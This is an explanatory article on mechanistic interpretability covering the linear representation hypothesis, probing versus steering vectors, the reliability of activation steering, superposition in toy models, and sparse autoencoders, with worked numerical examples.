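For the residual stream, normalization limits the argument roughly to rotations, because stretching the space would change the lengths by which the model divides activations. The argument also covers only the model's design, and training may still favour some axes. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the choice of axes affects training even if it wouldn't affect the finished model. Anthropic published a note on the subject, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, in March 2023.

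A privileged basis can encourage features to line up with neurons, since ReLU can then cut off the low values of one feature without affecting the others. But this alignment isn't guaranteed, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues call a representation basis-aligned only if every feature direction has a single non-zero entry, and partially basis-aligned if most entries of each direction are 0.

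### Adding and scaling

The formula gives each feature one number and one direction. Olah now calls this definition confusing because it combines two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He uses *linear representation* only for the second claim, which has two parts. Features combine by addition, so the vector for a formal French text is the sum of a vector for French and a vector for formality. A feature's vector also scales with its intensity, so a stronger feature has a longer vector that points in the same direction.

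A feature can meet both conditions and still have more than one dimension. Suppose a model represents red as (1, 0), yellow as (0, 1), orange as (0.71, 0.71) and the other hues as other points on the unit circle. Orange at double intensity is (1.42, 1.42). Hue takes up two dimensions rather than a single direction, but each hue's vector still gets longer as the colour gets more intense, and the model can still add that vector to one for shape.

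Each hue in this example has its own ray, starting at the zero point. Someone who only wants to detect orange, or to make the model produce more of it, can treat that ray as an ordinary feature direction. Olah thinks the evidence from probes and steering still holds, because it concerns addition and scaling and doesn't depend on features being one-dimensional. He also thinks it matters more that features add and scale than that they are one-dimensional. If some features have several dimensions, researchers can adapt most interpretability work, but if features don't add and scale, they will have to reconsider basic questions such as how to think about a model's weights.

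It isn't always clear whether to count something as one feature with two dimensions or as two features that occur together. For example, orange could be a red feature and a yellow feature active at the same time. Olah suggests looking for continuity. If a model represented midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence that it has one continuous feature for days rather than seven separate ones.

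A representation can also fail the scaling condition even when a dot product recovers the feature's value exactly. Suppose the vector is (0, 0) for no French, (1, 0) for a little and (0, 1) for a lot. The dot product with (1, 2) gives 0, 1 and 2. But (0, 1) isn't a multiple of (1, 0), and doubling (1, 0) gives (2, 0), which the model never produces. Olah considered adding a third condition, that features be approximately readable, but was unsure how to define it and whether it belonged in the definition.

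Addition alone can't represent which property belongs to which object. The sum red + square + blue + circle is the same for a red square next to a blue circle as for a blue square next to a red circle. To distinguish them, a model needs something more, such as different directions for the first and second objects. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) argue that the success of feature vectors is incomplete until researchers understand whether and how networks combine them to represent more complicated relationships.

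### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis has a weak and a strong version because the formula can hold for some of a network's features without holding for all of them. In Smith's slightly loose wording, the weak version covers some or many of the features that a network uses, and the strong version covers all or the vast majority of them.

He thinks the weak version is well supported and the strong one is probably false. Finding many features that are directions does little to confirm the strong version, especially if the methods used can only find directions.

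Smith distinguishes both versions from monosemanticity, the further assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. A network could represent everything along directions and still have many directions that nobody can interpret, such as the counter. If the strong version and monosemanticity were both true, a large enough list of features would completely describe the model. One proposal for making AI safe is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is harmless, which seems to require something close to this.

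Smith's main objection to the strong version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without explicitly representing it. A chess program probably represents the board explicitly, but it may have no vector whose value stands for the rule for how knights move. Many small circuits and heuristics might together produce only legal moves. Even if the program did look up an explicit rule, another part would have to apply it, and eventually some process must do so without looking up a further rule.

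So the strong version could be false. Researchers have also found features that no single direction captures, such as the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law.

### What a testable claim has to name

Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because whenever a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can reply that the hypothesis wasn't about that feature. The strong version is easier to refute, and they take the circular features as evidence against it. But they state it as a claim about all features, while Smith's version also allows for "the vast majority". To refute Smith's version, critics would also have to show that the exceptions are common.

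The vagueness matters more now that the term is popular. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers that mention the linear representation hypothesis by name and found 2 new ones in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method. Evidence about one feature in one layer can then seem to support using that method on a different feature in a different layer.

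Lee and colleagues propose that every claim should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix *W* and constant vector *b* make

W × activation + b

a good enough estimate of the feature's value, meaning that the average error over the data stays below a tolerance fixed in advance. For example, someone might claim that in GPT-2, after the sixth layer, a linear function of the last token's residual stream can tell French Wikipedia sentences from English ones with at most 2% errors. An experiment could show that this is false.

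A small GPT model that researchers trained on records of the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes were right only 62–75% of the time when they classified stones as black or white. When the probes instead classified stones as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, they were right 99% of the time at the fourth layer.

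An activation can contain enough information to work out a stone's colour even when no dot product can distinguish black from white. Let *m* be 1 if the stone belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The stone is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. If the model represents *m* and *t* along two directions, black stones are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white stones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the black stones from the white ones.

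The layer also matters. The main theoretical arguments that Lee and colleagues review apply only to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle of the model. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for properties such as truthfulness and refusal worked best at layer 15. Results from one model don't necessarily hold for another, because models with different training data or designs have different activation spaces.

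The meaning of a feature can depend on the data used to study it, even when its name stays the same. One study in the survey looked at gender through pairs of words like *king* and *queen*, and another looked at gender bias in sentences about a nurse. The gender directions from these two studies may differ.

The definition requires only that a linear function can read the feature. If a model represented increasing amounts of French as the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the feature would meet this definition but not Olah's scaling condition. Lee and colleagues treat the model's use of the representation as a separate claim. To test that claim, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the output changes as expected for that feature.

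## Reading a feature, changing it, and whether the model uses it

When feature directions aren't at right angles, reading a feature and changing it require different vectors.

Suppose that a model with two-number vectors has (1, 0) as its direction for cats and (0.6, 0.8) as its direction for happiness. For a text with a cat value of 2 and a happiness value of 1, the activation is

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

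The dot product with the cat direction is 2.6, which is too high because happiness contributes 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) gives the correct value:

2.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 2

The cat probe works for every text because its dot product is 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happiness direction. The matching probe for happiness is (0, 1.25).

To change only the cat value, we have to add the cat direction. Adding (1, 0) raises the cat value from 2 to 3 and leaves happiness at 1. Adding the cat probe instead gives (3.6, 0.05), where the cat value has risen to about 3.56 but happiness has fallen to about 0.06.

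Many experiments delete a feature by subtracting the activation's projection onto a direction, which uses the same vector to read the feature and to change it. In this example, that would turn (2.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), and the cat value would be −0.6 instead of 0.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, also use cats and happiness to illustrate the difference. They show that a probe has to be nearly at right angles to the directions of all other features, but that those directions don't have to be at right angles to one another. A feature's direction and its probe can even be almost unrelated. With four numbers per vector, one can have:

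- cat direction (1, 0, 3, 0) and cat probe (1, 0, 0, 3)
- happiness direction (0, 1, 3, 0) and happiness probe (0, 1, 0, 3)

Both probes read their features perfectly, yet the cosine between the cat direction and the cat probe is only 0.1, while the cosine between the cat and happiness directions is 0.9. Garg and colleagues prove that the same can happen with large numbers of features, but only with long vectors. If all directions and probes have lengths close to 1, each probe must point in nearly the same direction as its feature.

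### What happens when the coordinates change

If every activation coordinate is multiplied by 100, feature directions have to be multiplied by 100 and probes divided by 100 to keep the probes' readings the same. In the same way, a shop that switches from metres to centimetres multiplies the figure for its stock of cloth by 100 and divides its price per unit by 100, which leaves the value of the stock unchanged.

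If the first number of every activation doubles, the activation (2.6, 0.8) becomes (5.2, 0.8). The cat direction is a piece of an activation, so its first number doubles too, which changes the direction from (1, 0) to (2, 0). But the probe's first number has to halve, which changes the probe from (1, −0.75) to (0.5, −0.75), to keep the result at 2.6 − 0.6 = 2.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give the general rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a matrix transforms all activations, the same matrix transforms the feature directions, but the probes must be transformed by its inverse with the rows and columns swapped. The difference is easy to miss because the two matrices are the same for a rotation, and because programs store both feature directions and probes as plain lists of numbers that don't show which kind of vector they hold.

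The cosine between the cat direction and the cat probe was 0.8 before the change and is about 0.55 after it. Such a cosine is therefore meaningful only if there is a reason to prefer one set of coordinates. According to Yao and colleagues, there is no such reason for the queries and keys of an attention head. Any invertible change to the queries leaves the model's output the same if the keys are changed to compensate.

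### Three ways to obtain a vector

To train a probe, researchers collect activations from texts with and without the feature, then adjust a vector *w* until the logistic function of *w* · activation is close to 1 for texts with the feature and close to 0 for the others. The resulting *w* is an estimate of the vector for reading the feature, but it also picks up anything else that helps with the prediction. For example, if the French texts in the data were mostly about men, a probe for French could partly become a probe for texts about men.

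A **difference of averages** estimates a feature's direction by subtracting the average activation of texts without the feature from the average of texts with it. This cancels the baseline and every feature that is equally strong in both groups. The result estimates the feature direction multiplied by the difference in the feature's average value. Suppose the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happiness direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the cat texts have average values of 2 for cats and 1 for happiness, and the other texts have 0 and 0.5, the difference is 2 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.3, 0.4). This tilts towards happiness because the cat texts are also happier on average.

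**A difference between paired prompts.** Each text with the feature is paired with one that differs only in that feature, so subtracting their activations cancels out happiness. The average of these differences equals the difference between the averages over the same prompts, so the improvement comes entirely from the choice of prompts. Contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, uses pairs made of the same two-choice question with two different answers, one of which shows the behaviour.

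Sometimes the choice of method hardly matters. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction from negative to positive sentiment in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The cosine between the trained probe's direction and the difference of averages was 0.99. Their prompts all followed one template and differed in only a few words, so there were few other features for the probe to separate from sentiment.

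*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a much larger gap when it compared 14 directions, ranging from a difference of averages to a trained probe, in six combinations of concept and model. The cosine between those two was 0.25–0.46, and the probe was the weaker steering vector. The researchers could add the probe 1.3–1.5 times as strongly for the same side effects, but this didn't make up for the difference in direction. Their formula multiplies this ratio by the cosine to estimate the probe's effect, which comes to between about a third and 70% of the effect of the difference of averages. The formula matched the shape of the measured curves, with correlations of 0.91–1.00, but its estimates were too low in two places.

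### Word pairs and the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to connect reading and changing mathematically. They distinguish three claims that researchers make when they say that a concept has a linear representation:

- **Subspace:** the offsets between paired words, such as queen − king and woman − man, are parallel.
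- **Measurement:** a linear probe can estimate the probability that the concept has a certain value, for example that the next word is French.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

Their concepts are properties of the next word that can vary while everything else stays the same, such as gender, which differs between *king* and *queen*. *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk on this work, points out that such a concept only has to be something people can describe, whether or not it plays any part in the model. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and English-to-French are separable because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word can't be both French and Russian.

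The measurement claim follows from the subspace claim in a few steps. Each word's score is a dot product with the final vector, and softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities, so

log [ P(queen) / P(king) ] = final vector · (queen − king)

This dot product is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, so if it is 1.1, *queen* is about three times as probable as *king*. If the offsets of all gender pairs are parallel, one direction gives this logarithm for every pair, up to a positive factor that differs between pairs. Unlike a trained probe, this direction can't reflect a chance association between French and men in a set of texts.

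For the intervention claim, Park and colleagues consider pairs of contexts like "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding the difference between their final vectors should raise the score of *queen* relative to *king* and leave the score of *King* relative to *king* unchanged. The difference must therefore have a positive dot product with the gender offsets and a dot product of 0 with the offsets of every separable concept. The cat direction in the earlier example is related to the two probes in the same way.

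Park and colleagues wanted to calculate the intervention vector from the word pairs because context pairs that differ in only one concept are hard to find. But the choice of coordinates for the final vectors is arbitrary, so training doesn't determine the angles between the unembedding columns. They therefore replaced the ordinary dot product *u* · *v* with the causal inner product *u* · *Mv*, where *M* is a matrix that makes all separable concepts orthogonal. They prove that *M* turns each concept's reading direction into its intervention vector if enough separable concepts exist.

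In the example with cats and happiness, the matrix with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64) turns the cat probe (1, −0.75) into the cat direction (1, 0), and the happiness probe (0, 1.25) into the happiness direction (0.6, 0.8). The ordinary dot product of the two probes is −0.94, but their causal inner product is 0.

Park and colleagues estimate *M* for a real model by computing the covariance matrix of the unembedding columns, which measures how their entries vary together across the vocabulary, and inverting it. They assume that knowing a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is French gives almost no information about its gender. Other matrices would also satisfy their conditions, and the researchers have no principle for choosing among them.

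#### The tests on LLaMA-2

They tested 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Of these, 22 came from BATS, the analogy test that Gladkova and colleagues built for word embeddings. Four were pairs of languages, and the last was the difference between common and rare synonyms, such as *bad* and *terrible*.

For each concept, Park and colleagues averaged the offsets of all word pairs except one and projected the remaining offset onto the average. For comparison, they also projected the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs. The real pairs matched the average much better than the random pairs did for 26 concepts, but not for the relation between a thing and one of its parts.

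The direction from French to Spanish also worked as a probe. It separated French from Spanish Wikipedia contexts, although Park and colleagues had calculated it only from pairs of words. The gender direction couldn't separate these contexts.

In the intervention test, the model's most probable next word after "Long live the" was initially *king*. Adding the gender vector at a strength of 0.1 made *Queen* the top word, and a strength of 0.2 made it *queen*. At 0.3, *king* was no longer among the top five. In a related test, the gender vector raised the probability of *queen* relative to *king* without changing that of *King* relative to *king*.

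The intervention adds the vector after the last layer, where only the unembedding follows. It therefore changes the logarithm of P(queen)/P(king) by the same amount in every context, and that amount can be calculated in advance. The test confirms that the unembedding columns have the right geometry, but it doesn't show that any layer uses the gender direction.

#### The objection from high dimensions

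Park and colleagues also reported that most pairs of separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that almost any two directions are nearly orthogonal under it. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of this LLaMA-2 model. The matrix *M* strengthens this effect by spreading the vocabulary's vectors as evenly as possible over all directions.

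The article tests a later paper that applied the same inner product to categories such as animals and mammals in Google's Gemma. Nonsense categories, such as one containing *toaster*, *penguin* and *cactus*, showed the same geometry as the real ones, and so did a matrix of random numbers. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

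Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence for the causal inner product. The objection doesn't affect the comparison with random word pairs or the probe for French and Spanish, because chance wouldn't produce either result. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* also notes two limits of the word-pair method. Each word has to be a single token, so the method can't define concepts like truthfulness. A pair can also stand for several concepts; *king* and *queen*, for example, differ in both gender and rank in a deck of cards.

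### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A successful probe shows only that the activation contains the information. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) stresses that a feature can be easy to decode and still have no effect on the model's output.

#### Othello

The clearest evidence that a model uses the information probes can read comes from a GPT model trained on Othello games. The model has eight layers and was trained to predict legal moves from the moves so far. The first study of it, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), found that non-linear probes could recover the board state but linear probes did poorly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then changed the probes' labels for each square from "black", "white" or "empty" to "mine", "yours" or "empty".

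These probes scored 62–75% for black or white and about 99% for mine or yours. Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game would get 61.8%. The probes for mine or yours got 90.9% even at the earliest point in the model. On a model with random weights, linear probes got only about 35%, so the high accuracy depends on what the model learned.

Nanda and colleagues used the probes to edit the model's representation of the board. To turn an opponent's stone into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. In 1,000 positions, they compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Without the edit, the model made an average of 2.72 errors, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. With the edit, it made 0.10. An earlier and more complicated method, which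 adjusts the activation step by step with the help of a non-linear probe, averaged 0.12 errors. When they erased a stone, the errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. So the model uses these directions to choose its moves, and here the vectors that read the board state also worked for changing it.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained Othello models of several sizes and found a linear representation of the board even in those with a single layer. The smallest model made legal moves about 95% of the time. The one-layer models didn't use the representation to choose moves, but a model with four layers and one attention head per layer did.

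Even in the large model, the board doesn't fully explain how the model predicts legal moves. Towards the end of a game, the model often has the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has shortcuts for the endgame. Editing the board still worked in the endgame, with an average of 0.11 errors.

#### Sentiment

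Tigges and colleagues ran similar tests on ordinary text. They built short movie reviews from a template, with either two positive words (*incredible*, *enjoyed*) or two negative ones (*horrible*, *hated*). They found a sentiment direction using several methods, including distributed alignment search, which trains the direction to have the largest possible effect on the model's output.

To test a direction, they ran the model on one review and replaced the activation's projection onto the direction with its value from a review of the opposite sentiment, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They counted how often the model's verdict flipped. The table compares this flip rate with how well each direction classified the words with the highest and lowest projections in ordinary web text, as judged by GPT-4. The word classification results are for GPT-2 small, and the flip rates are for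 the larger Pythia-1.4b.

| How they found the direction | Words classified correctly | Template reviews flipped | Real review phrases flipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Difference of averages | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Trained probe | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 86% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | not tested | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The probe was best at reading the feature, but it flipped the verdict on no more of the real phrases than the difference of averages did. The direction trained to change the output flipped three times as many. Nearly half of the real phrases still kept their original verdict, so one direction at one layer doesn't account for everything the model uses.

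Tigges and colleagues also deleted the sentiment direction while the model classified real reviews, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. If guessing would get 50%, a loss that large would take a model from 100% accuracy to 62%. Deleting the direction only at commas accounted for 36 of the 76 percentage points. Commas have no sentiment themselves, so the model must be storing the sentiment of the preceding words there and using it later.

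#### A feature that steering didn't change

Probes can also find a problem that steering fails to fix. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe detected one type of failure on medical exam questions with an accuracy above 0.8. The model answered 65.1% of the questions correctly without steering, and three attempts to steer it using the probe changed the model's accuracy by −0.4, −1.7 and −1.4 percentage points. A good probe therefore doesn't guarantee a useful steering vector. The result doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information, since a different vector, layer or strength might have worked.

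### How reliable steering is

Steering can work on average and still fail on many individual inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) applied contrastive activation addition to many behaviours, with 250 training examples and 500 test examples for each, and measured the difference between the scores of the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't. Steering raised this difference on average, but lowered it in 29–43% of the test examples, depending on the type of prompt used for training. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, it lowered the difference about half the time, as an unrelated vector would.

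*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same problem, examined 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat to find the cause. Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering would work. The first is how closely the activation differences between paired prompts agree in direction. If their average cosine similarity is high, one vector can represent them all. The second is how well the activations with and without the behaviour separate along the steering vector, measured as the distance between the two averages relative to the spread within each group.

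Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. That fits the results, but the activation differences between paired prompts would also point in different directions if the prompts differed in ways other than the behaviour. He did find that seven types of training prompt gave vectors that had clearly different directions for the same behaviour but steered about equally well.

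Later work found the same unevenness. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that steering results vary with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. It too looks for predictors in how well the two groups of activations separate. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed steering strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. It uses the model's hidden states to try to predict, before the model finishes its answer, whether steering will succeed.

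Another way to predict how well steering will work requires no steering data. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer as if it were the final one, and measured how often the correct next word ranked first. He then added a difference of averages at each layer and measured how much the probability of a chosen word rose. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the best logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted the largest rise, with rank correlations of 0.86–0.91 on five models. For continents, the accuracy reached 0.70 and steering raised the probability by 0.77 on a Llama model. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the accuracy stayed below 0.05 and the probability typically rose by less than 0.01.

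The result depends on well-matched concepts. With five more varied tasks, such as arithmetic and geography, the correlation between tasks was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

Billa also found that the common practice of steering at the middle layer can fail completely. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, a small neural network recovered the right word from the activations more than 70% of the time on all five tasks. The logit lens got 0% at that layer, and steering had no effect until the late layers. Billa describes the concepts in the middle layers as present but non-linearly encoded. His measurements don't quite establish this, because the logit lens tests only one fixed linear map. A concept could lie along a clear direction that later layers haven't yet converted into the right word. In a separate test on a small Llama model, the refusal direction separated the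 two groups almost perfectly at the middle layer, and steering worked.

Adding more of the vector is not a good remedy when steering fails. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering failed on about a quarter of the prompts at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 shifted the scores in almost every case, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. A test based only on the scores of two answers would count such outputs as successes. Broader benchmarks can also miss side effects. AxBench covers 500 steering targets, but according to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), it checks for side effects only on fluency and instruction following.

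## How a layer holds more features than it has dimensions

If all feature directions had to be at right angles, GPT-3's residual stream could hold at most 12,288 features, one for each dimension. That is probably far too few for everything a language model can write about. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several members of the research team, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if some of their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The drawback is that an active feature changes the readings of features whose directions overlap with its own.

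### Three features in a plane

Suppose that a model with two-number vectors has to store three features, with directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

- cats: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- sport: (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. If an English text about cats has a cat value of 1, its activation is (1, 0), and the dot products of that activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative numbers into 0, which gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

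For a French text about cats, where both values are 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The cat reading is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the French reading is also 0.5, and the sport reading is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the right two features show up, but at half strength. If the French value is only 0.5, the cat reading is 0.75 and the French reading is 0, the same as for an English text with a cat value of 0.75. If all three values are 1, the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of the features.

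When one feature affects the reading of another, researchers call the effect interference. With only two features in a plane, a better probe can remove the interference. With three, a cat probe would have to be at right angles to both the French and sport directions, and the only such vector in the plane is (0, 0).

Interference matters less when features are sparse, meaning that each is 0 for most texts. If each of the three features is active in 5% of texts, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 0.7% of texts. Representing only cats and French, with directions at right angles, would avoid interference but cause errors in the 5% of texts that involve sport. If each feature were active in 80% of texts, leaving out sport would be better, because it would cause errors in 80% of texts, while representing all three would cause errors in about 90%.

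### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to find out whether they would arrive at such arrangements on their own. Each input is a list of *n* made-up feature values. Each value is 0 with probability *S*, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a vector *h* with only *m* numbers, so it learns a direction Wᵢ for each feature and adds them up:

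h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

It then reads each feature with the same direction, a learned constant bᵢ and ReLU:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(h · Wᵢ + bᵢ)

The model is trained to minimize the loss, which is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs. The researchers set each feature's importance, Iᵢ, in advance.

When five features of different importance had to share two dimensions, how many the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and didn't store the other three. Elhage and colleagues show that with sparser features, the four most important ones formed two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. When five equally important features were each active 5% of the time, their directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

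A version of the model without ReLU stored only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse the features were. In a linear network, interference from an extra feature always increases the loss at least as much as storing the feature reduces it. When only one feature is active, ReLU removes negative interference by setting it to zero, as in the example with 120-degree angles.

The pentagon also produces positive interference, which ReLU doesn't remove. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a value of 1 produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. Adding a constant of −0.31 would bring those readings to 0 but would also lower the feature's own reading to 0.69. Lengthening all directions to 1.2 and using a constant of −0.45 would restore that reading to 1, but a feature with a value of 0.5 would then read as 0.28. The trained networks had slightly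 negative constants and slightly longer directions, as a compromise.

The network switched abruptly between arrangements. When the researchers made one of the five features rarer, the other directions first moved closer to its direction. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon became two pairs of opposite directions, and the network stopped storing the rare feature.

To describe larger networks, Elhage and colleagues calculate what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies. They divide the squared length of the feature's direction by the sum of the squared projections of all directions, including its own, onto it. Three features at 120-degree angles each occupy 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension, so together they fill two dimensions. Each feature occupies 1/2 in an opposite pair and 2/5 in a pentagon. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features' fractions clustered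 at these values and a few others.

Networks can also compute with features in superposition. The absolute value of a number *x* is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so computing it normally takes two neurons per feature, or 40 neurons for 20 features. When the inputs were sparse enough, a network with 40 neurons computed approximate absolute values for more than 40 features. Superposition also made the toy networks more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes chosen to cause errors.

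### From toy networks to language models

These experiments prove that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that it does so in language models, because the researchers chose the features, made them sparse and rewarded the network directly for storing each one. A language model's training rewards only good predictions of the next token, and nobody has a list of its true features to check against. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real models too, but are much less sure that the geometric arrangements will.

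Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, are common in language models. This is consistent with superposition, but such neurons can also arise without it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each text contains exactly one of four equally likely features, and each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model's average loss is about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss falls to about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though it doesn't store either feature separately.

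Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) found direct evidence that directions in language models overlap. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, they computed 32 directions in two Llama models from pairs of opposites, such as *beautiful* and *ugly*. When they steered a word along one direction, the model's ratings of that word on the other scales also changed. The cosine between the steered direction and another scale's direction strongly predicted the size and sign of the change on that scale. A lack of space can't explain this overlap, since the smaller model has 3,072 dimensions and could fit all 32 directions at right angles. The cosines instead match how strongly people's ratings on the same scales are correlated, so overlap alone doesn't show that a model has run out of dimensions.

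### How many features fit

In theory, a layer can hold a very large number of features. Garg and colleagues use *m* for the number of features, *k* for the largest number that can be active at once, *d* for the number of dimensions and ε for the largest allowed error in any reading. Feature values lie between −1 and 1.

A decoder is a procedure that recovers the feature values from the activation. If the decoder can be as complicated as necessary, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. One decoder that works picks, from all the lists of feature values that would produce the activation, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

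The next layer of a language model starts by taking dot products, so it can't do such a search in one step. Garg and colleagues prove that recovering each feature with a single dot product requires at least about (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions, and that about k² log m are enough.

The k² comes from the worst case, in which all active features shift a reading the same way and their errors add up. To keep the total error below ε, each of the k features may contribute at most ε/k. If every feature is read with its own direction, the cosine between any two directions must be below ε/k. Random directions satisfy this if the number of dimensions is proportional to log m / (ε/k)², or k² log m / ε². The lower bound shows that better directions and separate probes can't reduce this number much.

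Adding a constant to the dot product and applying ReLU can clean up a reading, but it can't separate cases that the dot product doesn't already separate. If the result is positive exactly when the feature is active, the dot product must already be above some fixed threshold in exactly those cases.

Garg and colleagues require accurate readings for every combination of *k* active features. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) fixes one combination, draws the directions at random, and requires only that all readings be accurate with high probability. Positive and negative interference then partly cancel, so the total interference typically grows with √k instead of *k*, and about k log m dimensions are enough.

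The table compares the formulas for a million features, 100 of them active at once. It uses natural logarithms and ignores all constants, including the effect of ε, so it shows how the requirements grow but can't be used to predict the size of a real model.

| How the features are read | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---:|
| Any decoder, enough for every combination | k log(m/k) | 921 |
| Dot products, necessary for every combination | (k²/log k) · log(m/k) | 20,000 |
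| Dot products, enough for every combination | k² log m | 138,155 |
| Dot products, enough for one combination with high probability | k log m | 1,382 |

The constants can be large. For an error limit of 0.5, just enough to tell a feature with a value of 1 from an inactive one, the random construction in Garg and colleagues' proof needs about 2.2 million dimensions. That is more than one per feature, so superposition would save no dimensions. Vompa's formula, with no noise and a 99% chance of success, gives about 15,300 dimensions, which isn't far from GPT-3's 12,288. But the formula assumes random directions, and the directions of features that often occur together can overlap more than random ones would.

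In both formulas for how many dimensions are enough when using dot products, the number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with *m*, so doubling it roughly squares the number of features that fit if *k* stays the same. The number of features active at once is a much tighter limit.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for directions

If a layer uses superposition, researchers who want a list of its features can't simply go through its neurons or find directions at right angles one at a time. The most common method is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network, on the layer's activations. In Bricken and colleagues' version, this works as follows:

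1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector *x* at one place in the model.
2. For each feature on a long list, take the dot product of *x* with a learned encoder vector, add a constant and apply ReLU. The result fᵢ is the feature's estimated value.
3. Multiply each value by a learned direction dᵢ and add the results to a baseline *b*, to get the reconstruction b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
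4. Calculate the loss, which is the squared distance between *x* and the reconstruction plus a penalty λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).
5. Adjust all the vectors and constants to reduce the loss, and repeat with more activations.

The encoder vectors act as probes, and the dᵢ are the proposed feature directions. To work out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts where its value is highest.

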